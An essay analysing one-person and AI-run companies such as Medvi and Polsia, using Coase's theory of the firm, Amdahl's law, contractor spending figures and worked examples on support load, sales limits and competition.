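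Keeler counted five court cases involving Medvi, over text messages, emails, the unpaid invoices and a weight-loss pill that the plaintiff says cannot work. In the pill case, the plaintiff is suing OpenLoop and a pharmacy, not Medvi. Most of these claims are still only allegations, and big companies get sued too. For example, the US consumer regulator, the FTC (2026), announced in November that five states had joined its lawsuit accusing Hims & Hers of sharing customers' health information.

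Still, Medvi's small staff probably made things worse. Gallagher said in April that he had only recently learned of adverts that appeared to show AI-generated doctors. Either nobody at a company with $401 million of sales was watching how affiliates used its name, or he knew about the adverts and let them run.

AI wrote Medvi's code and answered its customers, so Techdirt slightly understates AI's role when it argues that the real contribution was to produce deceptive adverts faster. But AI can't be what set Medvi apart. According to one of the lawsuits, OpenLoop supplied at least a dozen nearly identical online shops, all of which could have used the same AI tools.

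### Staff on someone else's payroll

*The Nature of the Firm* (1937), by the economist Ronald Coase, argues that companies employ people because buying each piece of work from whoever offers the best price has its own costs. The buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and check the result. A company takes on staff when organising the work itself costs less than buying it, and stops growing when the next job would cost as much to organise inside as to buy.

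AI agents lower the cost of both buying work from outside and doing it in-house, so Coase's theory doesn't predict by itself whether companies will buy more from outside. Suppose a founder needs ten hours of design work a month, too little to justify an employee. A freelancer charges $800, and the founder spends three hours, worth $75 each, finding, briefing and checking people, for a total of $1,025. If an agent handles the paperwork and cuts the founder's time to one hour, the total drops to $875 and hiring a freelancer becomes more attractive. If the agent does the design itself for $50 and the founder spends two hours checking it, the total is $200 and the founder no longer needs the freelancer.

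Bowen, an economist at Gusto, measured solo owners' use of contractors. In 2025, 43.5% of them paid at least one contractor, and 61% of those paid two or more. The typical owner who used contractors spent about 10% of revenue on them, and about a quarter of these owners spent more than 25%. Design, media and marketing made up 27% of the contracted work, and business and financial jobs such as bookkeeping made up another 14%. Half of the relationships lasted at least five months.

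Scaled up to the whole country, that comes to about $72 billion a year, which Bowen compares to 1.1 million full-time salaries. About 13 million businesses share that total, so each spends only about $5,500 a year on average, or one full-time salary for every 11 or 12 businesses. The true figure may be lower, because Gusto sells a service for paying people and its customers are probably more likely than other solo owners to have someone to pay.

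So the typical solo business hasn't outsourced the work of even a small staff, as Medvi has. Early in 2024, before Medvi existed, the startup founder Dan Sutera told Confino that he would put "an asterisk" next to a one-person unicorn that relied on contractors. Bowen's figures cover a single year, so they can't show whether founders are now replacing employees with contractors or contractors with agents. But design and bookkeeping are among the jobs that agents do best, so freelancers may lose work to AI sooner than employees do.

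When a company buys work from outsiders, a competitor can buy the contractor and get its data, a risk that Coase's costs include but founders may forget. In August 2025 Remedy Meds, a competitor of Medvi, bought The Offer's business, including nearly a year of data on Medvi's visitors and how many of them became customers. A marketing employee who leaves for a rival can't legally take such files along.

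### A company with no staff and few contractors

Polsia, which uses AI agents to build and run small online businesses for other people, comes closer to the forecast. Ben Broca, also known as Ben Cera, launched it in December 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Polsia has more than 10,000 paying customers and expects $10 million of revenue this year, with Broca as its only employee. Agents handle his email, fix bugs and reply to customers. In May he raised $30 million, and an agent led some of the calls with investors, according to The GTMnow Podcast's *How He Built a $250M Company With Zero Employees* (2026).

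Polsia's published figures are at least consistent with one another. According to the venture firm True Ventures, Polsia had 1,000 companies and a $1 million annual run rate after one month, and 3,000 companies and a $3 million run rate a month later. At 10,000 customers and $10 million, revenue is still about $1,000 a year per customer, or $83 a month. Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* gives Polsia's price as $50 a month plus 20% of whatever the customer's business earns. If the other $33 came entirely from that share, the average customer would be selling about $167 a month. Some of the $33 may come from extra charges instead, in which case customers sell even less. So although Polsia itself has substantial revenue, most of the companies it runs can't be earning much yet.

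That affects how long the revenue lasts, because people who earn $167 a month will eventually stop paying $83 of it. If a fifth of 10,000 customers left every month, Broca would have to find 2,000 new ones each month to replace them. Polsia "has a lot of skeptics online", according to Mixergy's *#2306 Polsia* (2026). Model fees also made Broca lose money on some accounts while he used Anthropic's Claude, and he switched to a free Chinese model.

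He isn't the only one at this level. Asia Business Daily also reports Stripe's finding that the number of solo founders with more than $10 million in yearly revenue nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. The article gives no count, and Stripe has to infer which founders are solo.

### Why faster agents don't make a founder ten times faster

Suppose a founder works 50 hours a week. Agents can do 60% of the work, or 30 hours of it, ten times faster, so that part now takes three hours. The other 20 hours go on talking to customers, deciding what to build and similar jobs, and take as long as before. The week's work now takes 23 hours instead of 50, which makes the founder about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the agents finished instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, and the gain would be 2.5 times. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law:

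speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents do and s is how many times faster they do it.

| Share of work that agents do | Agents ten times faster | Agents instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

A founder who hands 60% of the work to agents gains little from faster ones. Agents a hundred times as fast as the founder would raise the gain only from 2.2 times to 2.46. Handing over more kinds of work helps much more. If the founder spends six hours a week reviewing the agents' work, what was a 50-hour week takes 29 hours, and the gain falls to 1.7 times. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic, which sells such agents, now calls human attention the bottleneck.

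A gain of two or even five times doesn't turn a $58,000 business into one with $401 million of sales. Gallagher paid other companies to do the slow 40% of the work, and Frind chose a product whose slow work hardly grew with the number of users. The formula describes how fast a founder gets through a given list of jobs, but how large the business can grow also depends a good deal on choosing one that requires few jobs.

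Some work grows with the number of customers, whatever the founder chooses. If one customer in 20 asks for help each month and AI agents settle 90% of the requests, a company with 10,000 customers has 50 requests left for people to handle. At ten minutes each, those take about eight hours a month. With 250,000 customers, 1,250 requests are left, and they take about 208 hours a month, more than one full-time job.

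### What founders still hire people for

The cost of mistakes also grows with the number of customers. Medvi's chatbot at first made up drug prices, which Gallagher honoured, and described products that didn't exist. If a chatbot quoted $50 too little to 1% of 250,000 customers, honouring the prices would cost $125,000. A founder with no staff has to notice the problem, decide what to do and fix it, at whatever hour it happens.

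Some customers also want to deal with a person, which limits how much one founder can sell. If each $100,000 contract takes 30 hours of meetings, a founder with 20 hours a week for sales can close about 33 a year, worth $3.3 million. A founder who sells $50 subscriptions through a website has no such limit. In 2024 Alex Gurevich, an investor at Javelin Venture Partners, told Confino that this was why the first one-person unicorn would probably sell to consumers. Companies that buy software expect regular customer service and ask more about security. Gurevich named online shops selling directly to consumers as another candidate, seven months before Medvi opened.

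Sutera said at the time that AI couldn't close a sale with a major client. Broca's fundraising calls suggest that this has become less true. But the investors were still relying on Broca himself, and they would have had to consider what would happen to the company if he fell ill.

Someone also has to take legal responsibility for the company. When Medvi didn't pay The Offer, a judge let The Offer freeze Gallagher's assets as well as Medvi's, because he had personally guaranteed the company's debts. A limited company normally protects its owner's assets from creditors, but suppliers often ask the owner of a very small company for a personal guarantee. In an earlier case over unsolicited text messages, the plaintiff served Medvi in May 2025. Medvi never responded, and the plaintiff later dropped the case. Gallagher may have ignored the lawsuit on purpose, but a company with a lawyer on staff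 would be less likely to miss a court deadline.

A very small team also has to keep its service running on nights and holidays. A promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time allows less than nine hours of failure a year, so one overnight outage could break it. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Agents can monitor and restart the servers, which may be enough for a founder to sleep through the night until a fault occurs that the agent can't fix or has caused.

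Outsourcing doesn't remove security risks either. In January 2026 a hacker broke into OpenLoop's systems and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. Customers of the shops it supplies may never have heard of OpenLoop. A founder with no security staff has little chance of judging a supplier's defences in advance.

Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from a written description, sells a product that does the work of programmers, yet it grew from 45 staff to 146 as its revenue quadrupled. Revenue per employee rose by only about a quarter, so most of the growth came with more people. Lovable had money and rivals, and hiring was presumably a quicker way to grow than staying at 45. James Currier, a venture capitalist who expects three-person unicorns rather than one-person ones, raised the most common human objection to working alone when he told Confino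 that solo founders get lonely and "end up making bad decisions".

### When rivals can build the same product

Lower building costs help competitors as much as they help the founder. If 10,000 small firms would each pay $20 a month for a scheduling tool that costs $4 a month per customer to run, the market yields $1.92 million a year after running costs. If building and maintaining the tool costs $400,000 a year, four companies can share the market and make money. If agents cut that to $40,000, the market can support 48 companies, each with about 208 customers and almost no profit. If newcomers then halve the price to win customers, it can support only 18. In all three cases, the first founder earns good money only until the others arrive.

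New competitors do seem to be arriving. New business applications in the US information sector, which includes software, rose by about 45% in a year, according to a Bank of America Institute analysis reported by Asia Business Daily. That was the largest rise of any industry, and the sector also had the largest fall in the share of applicants who planned to hire staff. Launches on Product Hunt had already nearly doubled in three years. The Wall Street Journal's account of Broca also raises the worry that a rival with the same AI tools can copy an idea quickly.

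A company can escape this if it has something rivals can't generate in a week, such as a trusted name, data nobody else has, or a long contract. Medvi had none of these. It rented its doctors and pharmacies from a supplier that would do the same for anyone, so it could compete only on advertising. In 2025 it earned roughly $260 of profit per customer on about $1,600 of sales. If rival shops bid up the cost of reaching each customer by $260, all of that profit would go to Facebook and the affiliates.
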